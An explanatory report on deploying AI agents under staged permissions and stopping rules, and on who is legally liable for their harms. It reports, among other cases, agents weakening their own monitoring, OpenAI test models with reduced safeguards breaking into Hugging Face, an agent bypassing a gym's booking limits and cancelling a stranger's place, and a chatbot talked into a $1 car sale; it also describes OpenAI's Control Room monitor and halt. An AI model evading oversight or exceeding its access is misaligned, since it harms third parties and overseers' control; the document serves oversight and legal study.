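An agent that passes a trial can receive its full permission in stages. The retailer could first let it pay refunds of up to $25 on its own, then raise the cap to $50 and finally to $100. At each stage an employee would grade 210 refunds chosen at random, and the retailer would raise the cap only if five or fewer were wrongful payments. With 10,000 requests a week, the agent would handle 210 cases within hours, but the retailer should wait at least a month before raising the cap so that fraudsters have time to notice the new rules.

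The sample has to come from the refunds that the latest increase allowed. Otherwise, hundreds of easy $20 refunds could hide a poor record on $90 ones. A lack of complaints is little evidence that the refunds were correct, because customers who receive money by mistake seldom report it. If the agent fails at any stage, the cap should drop back immediately, because narrowing the permission too soon loses the retailer only some staff time. An increase can wait for more evidence.

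### A stopping rule for account changes

Suppose the agent has passed its trial of 4,700 account changes and now makes 500 a week without approval. Its limit is 0.1%, or two wrong changes in every 2,000. The retailer counts confirmed mistakes in each four-week period, and software restores the approval step after the third. A single change to somebody else's account also restores it, because the account tool should make that impossible and must have failed.

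If the agent's true failure rate is p and the retailer finds every mistake, the expected number in four weeks is m = 2,000p. When mistakes are rare and independent, the chance of three or more is approximately

1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2)

If the retailer finds only half of the mistakes, m is half as large.

| True failure rate | Wrong changes expected in 4 weeks | Chance of a stop if the retailer finds every mistake | Chance of a stop if it finds half |
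|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 99.7% | 88% |

A good agent, with a failure rate of 0.02%, would have about a 10% chance of being stopped unnecessarily in a year. The retailer would then review another 4,700 changes at $2 each, for a total of $9,400, which is slightly more than the cost of two wrong changes and which it can afford. Waiting for a fifth mistake would produce fewer unnecessary stops, but an agent failing at three times its limit would then have a 29% chance of not being stopped in a given four weeks, compared with 6% if the retailer stops it at the third mistake.

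The rule depends on how quickly the retailer learns about mistakes. If a fault suddenly made 10% of changes wrong, the agent would make its third mistake after about 30 changes, or ten hours. If customers took three days to report it, the agent would make another 214 changes in the meantime, about 21 of them wrong, at a cost of roughly $86,000. Sending a message to the customer's old contact details after each change would shorten the delay. Checking a random fifth of the changes would not help much on its own, since at a failure rate of 0.1% the sample would include an average of one mistake every ten weeks.

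Once the rule has stopped the agent, an employee approves every change until engineers have found the cause and the agent has passed the full test again. The team that runs the agent should not be able to waive this requirement, because the team will nearly always have a plausible reason for treating the third mistake as a special case.

### When the model changes

Developers withdraw old models, and some update a model without changing its name. The retailer should use a fixed version where the developer offers one, but it will eventually have to switch to a newer model. The retailer's 4,700 trials tested only the old model. The replacement may be better on average and still misread a kind of request that the old model handled well.

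Before repeating the whole trial, the retailer can do a cheaper check by running the new model on the 4,700 requests it has already graded and comparing the two models' decisions. If they differ on 60 requests, employees need to grade only those 60, for $120 instead of $9,400, because the old grades still apply wherever the decisions are identical. This check quickly exposes a worse model, but the retailer still needs a new trial before unsupervised changes resume, because a model that asks customers different questions will get different answers, and old requests don't include new kinds of fraud.

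An agent can change without anyone deciding to update it, for example when somebody revises the documents it consults. Pan and colleagues count this as another reason for earlier evidence to expire. An agent that stores notes from past cases may also drift in its behaviour. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the act's requirements.

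The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. Since December 2022, a device's maker has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The plan describes each intended change, how the maker will develop, test and release it, and its possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, provided they pass the plan's tests. Any other significant change needs a new review. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider specified the changes in its original assessment.

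The retailer can write such a plan for itself. Rewording the agent's greeting might need only a quick replay of old requests. A new model would need the replay and then a full trial with the approval step in place, and a new tool would require the retailer to review its list of tiers. The FDA plan's main advantage is that someone agrees to the tests before anyone is impatient to release the update.

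### Stopping an agent in time

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a faulty software change and a poor procedure for stopping the system. In July its staff installed new software on seven servers but missed an eighth, which still held a program the firm had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August the new software reused a setting that switched on the old program, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when it had filled them. In about 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

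The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order describes 97 internal emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there too. A firm in that position should cut off the system's ability to trade before looking for the cause.

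Regulators can also withdraw permission in steps, as California did with the driverless taxi company Cruise. On 10 August 2023, one state agency allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a collision with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked it to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect restored human supervision without banning the technology. But a regulator that relies on a company's account of an accident can't act quickly if the account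 is incomplete. The suspension came 22 days after the accident, partly because, according to the DMV, it had not initially seen footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this.

AI developers have begun to build faster controls. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring model inspects another model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control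 Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate controls.

At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds. A retail agent that wrongly paid one $100 refund every second would lose $3,500 in that time. A halt this fast is very useful against repeated errors but not against a single instant deletion, and the 35 seconds begin only once a person or system has decided to intervene.

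The retailer's halt should revoke the agent's credentials for paying refunds and changing accounts, because blocking the model's output does not cancel a payment already in the queue. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so the agent should have no access to the halt or the logs. Any employee on duty should be able to use the halt without asking a manager, and the retailer should rehearse using it.

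The retailer also needs a plan for the refund claims that pile up after it stops the agent. If it has moved its refund staff to other jobs, it will be reluctant to stop the agent even when it should. It could keep a few trained people available, pay the smallest claims automatically under a fixed rule, and tell other customers that their refunds will take several days.

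## Who is liable under present law

Even an agent that meets its threshold will cause some losses. The 26 wrong account changes a year that the retailer's limit allows would cost $104,000. Nobody can sue the agent for that money, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't own anything, owe a duty or appear in court as a defendant. A claimant, the person seeking compensation, has to attribute the agent's act to a person or company.

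Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law, because the system itself could not be liable, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself, though usually not if an employee goes off on "a frolic of their own". An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI agent. *Agentic AI*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, adds that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense either, since that means a person with authority to act for someone else.

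The claimant usually has to show a breach of contract or human negligence. The deployer can't excuse itself by arguing that its software acted outside its assigned role. Mallesons advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for what their AI agents do, which is prudent for planning but goes further than the law does.

### The deployer's promises and statements

A customer's easiest claim is often for breach of contract. The customer has to prove that a contract existed, that the deployer broke it, and that the breach caused a loss, but often doesn't have to prove that the deployer was careless. If a retailer's terms promise a refund for broken goods and its AI agent wrongly refuses one, the retailer has broken the contract, even if the agent did well in testing.

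A deployer can also be liable for what its software tells people. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), described in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a bill on AI liability. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused him the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including fees.

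Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But the reasoning applies equally to an agent that tells a customer a refund is on its way. A deployer with good test results would be better able than Air Canada to show that it hadn't been careless, but no better able to argue that someone else made the statement.

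American law also holds businesses to contracts that their software makes. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, like the states' Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, prevents a party from escaping a contract just because an electronic agent took part. E-SIGN adds the condition that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the party being bound. A refund settlement is easy to attribute to the retailer if it authorized its agent to settle refund claims. But if the agent offered a customer a free car, a court would have to ask whether the customer could reasonably have believed that the retailer had authorized the offer.

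A business can sometimes get out of a contract because of a mistake, particularly if the other side knew about it. In 2023 a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer didn't honour the sale and no court ruled on it, but a buyer who knows that an offer is absurd would have a weak claim. The defence is narrower when neither side is watching. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the country's highest court held that it had no right to. The court considered what the program's author knew when writing it, and found that the author hadn't known of any mistake. That approach suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it would be harder to apply to an agent whose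 author can't predict what it will agree to.

### Whether the deployer took enough care

Someone with no contract usually has to rely on negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

American courts sometimes judge the standard of care by comparing costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

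B < PL

This closely resembles the break-even calculation for reviewing an agent's actions. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 0.3% of account changes wrong and employees reviewing them would catch half of the errors. Review would prevent 0.5 × 0.003 × $4,000, or $6, of loss per change and would cost $2, so skipping it looks careless. If the agent's failure rate were 0.05%, review would prevent only $1 of loss per change, and the retailer could reasonably skip it.

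The retailer couldn't win just by showing that its reviewers were too careless to justify their cost, because a claimant can point to any other reasonable precaution the retailer failed to take, such as limiting the account tool to the logged-in customer. Courts treat Hand's formula as a guide, and judges often tell juries only to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

The thresholds, test results and logs that a deployer keeps will therefore become evidence. They help a company that acted on them, but they are very damaging to one that dropped a $2 check even though its own spreadsheet showed that the check would have prevented $6 of losses.

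In negligence claims, courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, which is money a person loses without suffering injury or property damage. There are exceptions, including for careless statements that a person relied on, as Moffatt did. But most mistakes a customer-service agent can make only cost people money, so a third party may prove that a company was careless and still recover nothing.

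Some duties in English law are non-delegable, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a party with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the party had to prevent, even if using the system was not negligent.

### Claims against the developer

A customer of the retailer normally has no contract with the company that built the agent, so a claim against the developer has to rest on negligence or product liability. Foreseeability is often the hardest element of negligence to prove. Abungu (2026), in an article on physical harm from AI, explains that the unpredictability that lets these systems find new solutions also lets them cause harm in ways that no human explicitly foresaw.

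The law doesn't usually require anyone to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where it exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

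A case about an agent may therefore depend on how broadly the court describes what happened. A developer probably could not have foreseen that its model would cancel the booking of the person at the head of a gym's waiting list, but it could easily have foreseen that an agent told to get a result would exploit a flaw in somebody else's software. The broader description seems fairer, since developers and governments have published many examples of such behaviour. Under that description, the defence that the harm was unforeseeable gets weaker with every incident that becomes public.

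Product liability depends on the condition of the product. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists three possible complaints against an agent's developer: defective design, inadequate safeguards, and failure to warn users of the agent's limitations. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a product liability theory. American courts have not resolved whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to go ahead so far as they concerned the app's design, but the parties later settled. As in negligence, a claimant who has lost only money will usually fail.

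The deployer's claim against the developer depends mainly on their contract, and software companies usually cap what they will pay. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the cap does not bind consumers or regulators, and that a court may look critically at a disclaimer by a company that in practice controlled the agent. The retailer might owe a customer $3,800 and be able to recover only a small part of it from the developer.

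*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a supplier can become directly liable for work it does for a customer. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, within an hour of applying. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of the traditional job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed older applicants to join the age claim.

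The judge has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone, but her reasoning suggests that a supplier whose software makes the decision is more exposed to liability than one that only sells a tool for carrying out an employer's instructions. That reasoning depends on American employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, so it would not make the supplier of a refund agent liable for a mistaken refund.

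### When the user is the one who gains access

A user who tells an agent to do something unlawful is responsible for that instruction, much as if they had done it themselves. Responsibility is harder to assign when the user gives a lawful instruction and the agent enters a system whose owner has forbidden it.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Perplexity did not attach the label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against using the agent in customers' password-protected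 accounts. The judge reasoned that the customers' permission did not replace Amazon's.

The appeal court suspended that order and then set it aside on 4 August. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity itself had intentionally accessed its computers. The agent sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was gaining access, with the agent's help. The agent could not be the intruder, because the act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, which means a person, and the agent is a tool.

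The judges also relied on the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping Perplexity break in. The court refused a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands. The case continues in the lower court.

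The ruling gives developers limited protection because it concerns one kind of claim on a preliminary record. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts another company's servers directly rather than through the user's device. Many agents work this way, running on a developer's or cloud company's servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that a website owner could still sue for trespass to chattels, which covers interference with property such as a computer.

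Website owners can also enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The same appeal court sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law in 2022, but a district judge then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

If the ruling means that the user is the person who gains access, the user is also the obvious person to sue or prosecute when that access is unauthorised. The federal act requires intention, which should protect a user who did not know where the agent was going, but would offer less protection to one who had read the website's ban and sent the agent in anyway.

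### The defence that California removed

Under California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law takes less away from defendants than it seems to. According to the committee's analysis, which cites Air Canada's failed attempt, supporters could not name a defendant who had ever won with this argument. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. The claimant must still establish duty, carelessness, causation and loss.

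The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text deals with this by preserving every other defence, including evidence on causation, on foreseeability and that someone else was more at fault. In a Californian court, the retailer could not escape liability by arguing that its agent had decided on its own to change an account, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the change, that a thief caused the loss, or that the developer should bear most of the blame.

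Those arguments can rely on the same facts as the forbidden one. Evidence that an agent did something wholly uncharacteristic supports both "the agent did it by itself" and "we couldn't have foreseen it". Judges will have to let juries consider that evidence when deciding what was foreseeable, but not as support for the defense that the agent acted by itself, and the law gives them no guidance on how to do this.

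### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led group, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. On 7 July 2026 it issued one on harm from AI, which the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but they have often cited the group's earlier ones, and English judges have decided very few cases on AI and liability. The statement covers unintended harm and leaves out data protection, public authorities' use of AI and how AI forms contracts.

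The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm caused by an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have done.

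Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) treats that sentence as being about causation, specifically whether the agent's own decision breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm. This reading fits the rest of the statement better than one close to strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how much care the defendant took. A criminal's decision often breaks the link. A knife maker is not generally liable for a stabbing, and an AI developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its system unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse when it should have. An agent's decision usually won't break the link, partly because there might then be nobody left to hold responsible. The claimant still has to show that somebody was careless. Freshfields reports that outside a few strict liability rules, where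 nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

The sentence also doesn't settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Elsewhere the statement treats careless users and the makers of narrow applications as more exposed to liability than the developers of general-purpose models, who will mostly not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The company that sold the retailer a purpose-built refund agent would therefore be at greater risk than the laboratory that developed the agent's underlying model.

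Claimants may struggle to prove what went wrong inside an agent. Normally they must show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply a more generous test from industrial disease cases, under which showing that the defendant materially contributed to the damage can be enough. That test could help a customer whose account was changed because a model misread a message and the retailer's software failed to check the account number.

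If the claimant was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a warning or failing to step in when errors first appeared, a court can reduce the damages but cannot dismiss the claim on that ground. The UKJT thinks professionals could also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products in Britain, probably doesn't cover an agent that is purely software, since it applies to goods. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing that limit.

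### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes on a disk or through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers, including software developers and companies that substantially modify a product. Only individuals can claim, and they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale while the product is under their control, such as those caused by a bad update or a missing security fix.

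Most people would find it very difficult to prove a defect in a language model. The directive therefore lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts will also be able to order a defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form. For an agent, the evidence might include logs, test results and records of earlier incidents.

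Courts will also be able to presume some of what the claimant has to prove. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives the main examples. A court may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use, such as when an agent deletes a family's photographs after being asked to rename a folder. It may presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. A manufacturer that fails to disclose evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

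Under the directive, claimants can recover only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property or data that they use only for work. Its recitals also exclude claims based only on pure economic loss, privacy violations or discrimination. That rules out most of the harm a refund agent can do. The family could claim for its photographs, but a customer whose refund went to a stranger could not use the directive to get it back.

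A manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Developers of agents are likely to rely on this defence often, but its availability will vary by country. Most of the countries whose plans Covington had reviewed by August, including Germany and the Netherlands, were keeping it, but Finland was not.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts would have to apply the old law and, as far as its wording allows,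 interpret it in line with the directive.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people with other kinds of loss by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and the Parliament failed to agree. Claims for lost money still depend on each country's law of contract and fault, and in some cases on data protection law.

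### The stranger at the gym

Andrew's agent cancelled a customer's place on a gym's waiting list, and that customer would probably recover nothing. Mallesons had found no Australian case on liability for an AI agent, so a court would start from general principles. The customer had no contract with Andrew, and a negligence claim would be difficult because the loss was trivial and purely economic. Australia's main consumer law governs conduct in trade or commerce, which would not normally include a private gym booking.

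The gym has a better claim if its terms forbid members from interfering with other people's bookings. A criminal case looks weak, because Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and Andrew says he learned of the cancellation afterwards. Claims against the software's makers would face the same problem of a trivial loss.

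Foreseeability would have been fairly easy to prove in a claim against Andrew. His agent had already found a way around the gym's booking limits before he asked it to move him up the list, so he had some warning of how it might do so. If the list had been for surgery and the delay had injured the stranger, that warning could have decided the case.

### The wrongly changed account

Suppose a fraudster persuades the retailer's agent to change the email address on a customer's account, then uses the account to buy $3,800 of goods. The fraudster is liable but hard to find, so the customer turns to the retailer.

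The customer can argue that the retailer broke an express or implied promise to look after the account with reasonable care. This avoids the problem of pure economic loss, because contract law routinely compensates lost money. In the EU and the UK, data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data secure and lets people claim compensation for a breach. In the United States, federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so the bank and the retailer might dispute who bears the rest.

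Blaming the fraudster is a weak defence for the retailer, because identity checks are meant to stop this kind of fraud. A failure rate below 0.1% would help show that the retailer had been careful overall, but the court would also ask why the agent accepted this request. If the customer had ignored a message warning of the change, the damages might be lower.

The retailer could then try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. It would have to show that the agent failed to perform as promised, and the developer would reply that the retailer chose the tools and wrote the instructions. The retailer's log could settle that argument. Neither the customer nor the retailer could claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the customer's loss is purely economic and the retailer is a company.

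### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face raises the question of attribution without the complication of a customer's request. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks, and it had reduced their safeguards for the test. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the resulting intrusion as inadvertent and "unprecedented".

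Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable*, wrote that nobody was quite sure of the answer. It is uncertain how the hacking laws apply, but Stan overstates the uncertainty about negligence. OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their task, so there was no separate deployer or user to blame. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and caused its losses. Foreseeability should not be a serious obstacle, because a company that tests whether a model can break into computers has already considered that it might. The parties might still dispute pure economic loss, depending on whether the models damaged Hugging Face's data or systems.

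On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. The complaint also cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further intrusions. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

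The Perplexity ruling helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. In that case, the court could identify a user who gained access to Amazon, whereas here OpenAI is the only party that could have gained access. A California court can also interpret the state's law differently from a federal court.

LASST's harder problem is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its models acted autonomously, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI knew what they were doing. That is probably why LASST alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Even if LASST proves this, knowing that agents were generally misbehaving may not count as knowing about this intrusion. OpenAI may also challenge LASST's right to sue, a problem Hugging Face would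 not have, because the computer crime law gives its civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected system or data.

### The main routes to compensation

The routes differ by country, and a claimant can often use more than one.

| Party | Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Contract | A promise, a breach and a loss | The terms excluded it, or the claimant knew the agent's offer was a mistake |
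| Deployer | Negligent misstatement | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | It took reasonable care, or nobody could reasonably have relied on the statement |
| Deployer | Negligence | A duty, carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm | It took reasonable care, or the loss was purely economic |
| Developer | Negligence | The same, for the way it designed, tested or described the agent | The deployer's use was unforeseeable |
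| Developer | EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, a covered type of damage and a causal link, with the help of presumptions | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, where national law allows this defence |
| Supplier acting for an employer | US discrimination law | The employer delegated hiring decisions to it, and these were discriminatory | It supplied only a tool, and the employer decided |
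| User | Negligence or a website's terms | Careless instructions that caused foreseeable harm, or a breach of the terms | The agent's act was unforeseeable, or the user never accepted the terms |
| User or developer | Computer misuse law | That party gained access without permission, with the required intention or knowledge | Someone else gained access, or the defendant didn't know |

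## How liability should be divided and insured

Under current law, a customer whose account the retailer's agent wrongly changed can probably recover the loss, but the stranger who lost a gym place to Andrew's agent probably can't. A liability rule determines who pays for such losses and also affects how carefully companies build and use agents. The US government is counting on that second effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who should pay or how careful developers have to be.

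### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for charging accident losses to whoever could avoid them most cheaply, to give that party a reason to avoid them. With AI agents, the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply varies from one failure to the next.

| What went wrong | Who could prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
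| The model misreads a common request | Developer | One correction helps every company that uses the model |
| The account tool accepts any account number | Retailer | An engineer restricts it to the logged-in customer |
| "Remove the old addresses" deletes one still in use | Retailer | The agent has to confirm each address first |
| A thief logs in with a password the customer gave away | Often the customer | The customer keeps the password secret |

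In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that the developer is generally the "least cost avoider" because it controls the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the cost of safety through its prices. This is right for a fault in the model, but not for an account tool that the retailer left open and the developer may never have seen.

Negligence law similarly uses Hand's formula to compare the cost of each extra precaution with the expected loss that precaution prevents. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 0.3% of account changes wrong, at $4,000 each. Calling the phone number on file costs $5 per change and cuts the failure rate to 0.1%. The call prevents $8 of expected loss, so the retailer would be negligent to skip it. Having a second employee check the call costs another $5 and cuts the rate to 0.05%. That prevents only another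 $2 of expected loss, so the retailer can skip the second check without being negligent.

### Why the amount of activity matters

A careful retailer still gets one change in 1,000 wrong, and under a negligence rule it doesn't have to pay for those mistakes. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a rule gives careful companies no reason to do less of a risky activity.

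Suppose the retailer began encouraging account changes it used to discourage, adding 10,000 a year at a profit of $3 each. If 0.1% of them failed and each failure cost the customer $3,800, the retailer would earn $30,000 and customers would lose $38,000. The retailer would go ahead under negligence, but strict liability would make it pay the $38,000, so it would drop the plan. Courts rarely ask whether a company should have done less of a lawful business, though in theory a court could call the extra changes careless.

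Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Reducing damages for careless victims encourages them to take care, but not to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk. Shavell found that no liability rule leads both sides to choose the right level of activity. With AI agents, the injurer's activity usually matters more. The retailer decides how many changes to automate and the developer decides whom to supply, while a stranger whose account the agent changes by mistake has no relevant activity to reduce.

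### Keeping negligence

Herbosch argues that today's agents are enough like traditional products for existing law to handle them, with some adjustments. Negligence law lets a developer release a useful but imperfect agent without paying for every error. It also holds users responsible if they know a tool's risks and use it recklessly.

In some medical cases where the cause of a loss is uncertain, courts award the patient the loss multiplied by the chance that proper treatment would have prevented it. Suppose the retailer carelessly skipped a phone call that would have stopped 40% of account thefts. A customer who lost $3,800 would get $1,520 under this rule, but nothing under the usual test, because the call probably wouldn't have prevented the theft.

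The main objection is that negligence is too hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Herbosch largely agrees, and warns that without a presumption or something like it, victims will bear the losses. A victim who lost $3,800 won't pay an expert $30,000 to recover it. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law would work well in some respects but might penalise the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated.

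One adjustment Herbosch proposes is to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American producers are liable without fault. Many lawsuits over models would then become strict liability claims, so his position is closer to the reformers' than his paper's title suggests.

### Paying regardless of fault

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The rule also encourages precautions that a court would not think to require, because a developer that pays for every loss will look for any cheap way to prevent one. American law already applies strict liability to ultra-hazardous activities such as blasting, and the Future of Life Institute wants it to cover the most powerful AI systems when they cause catastrophic harm.

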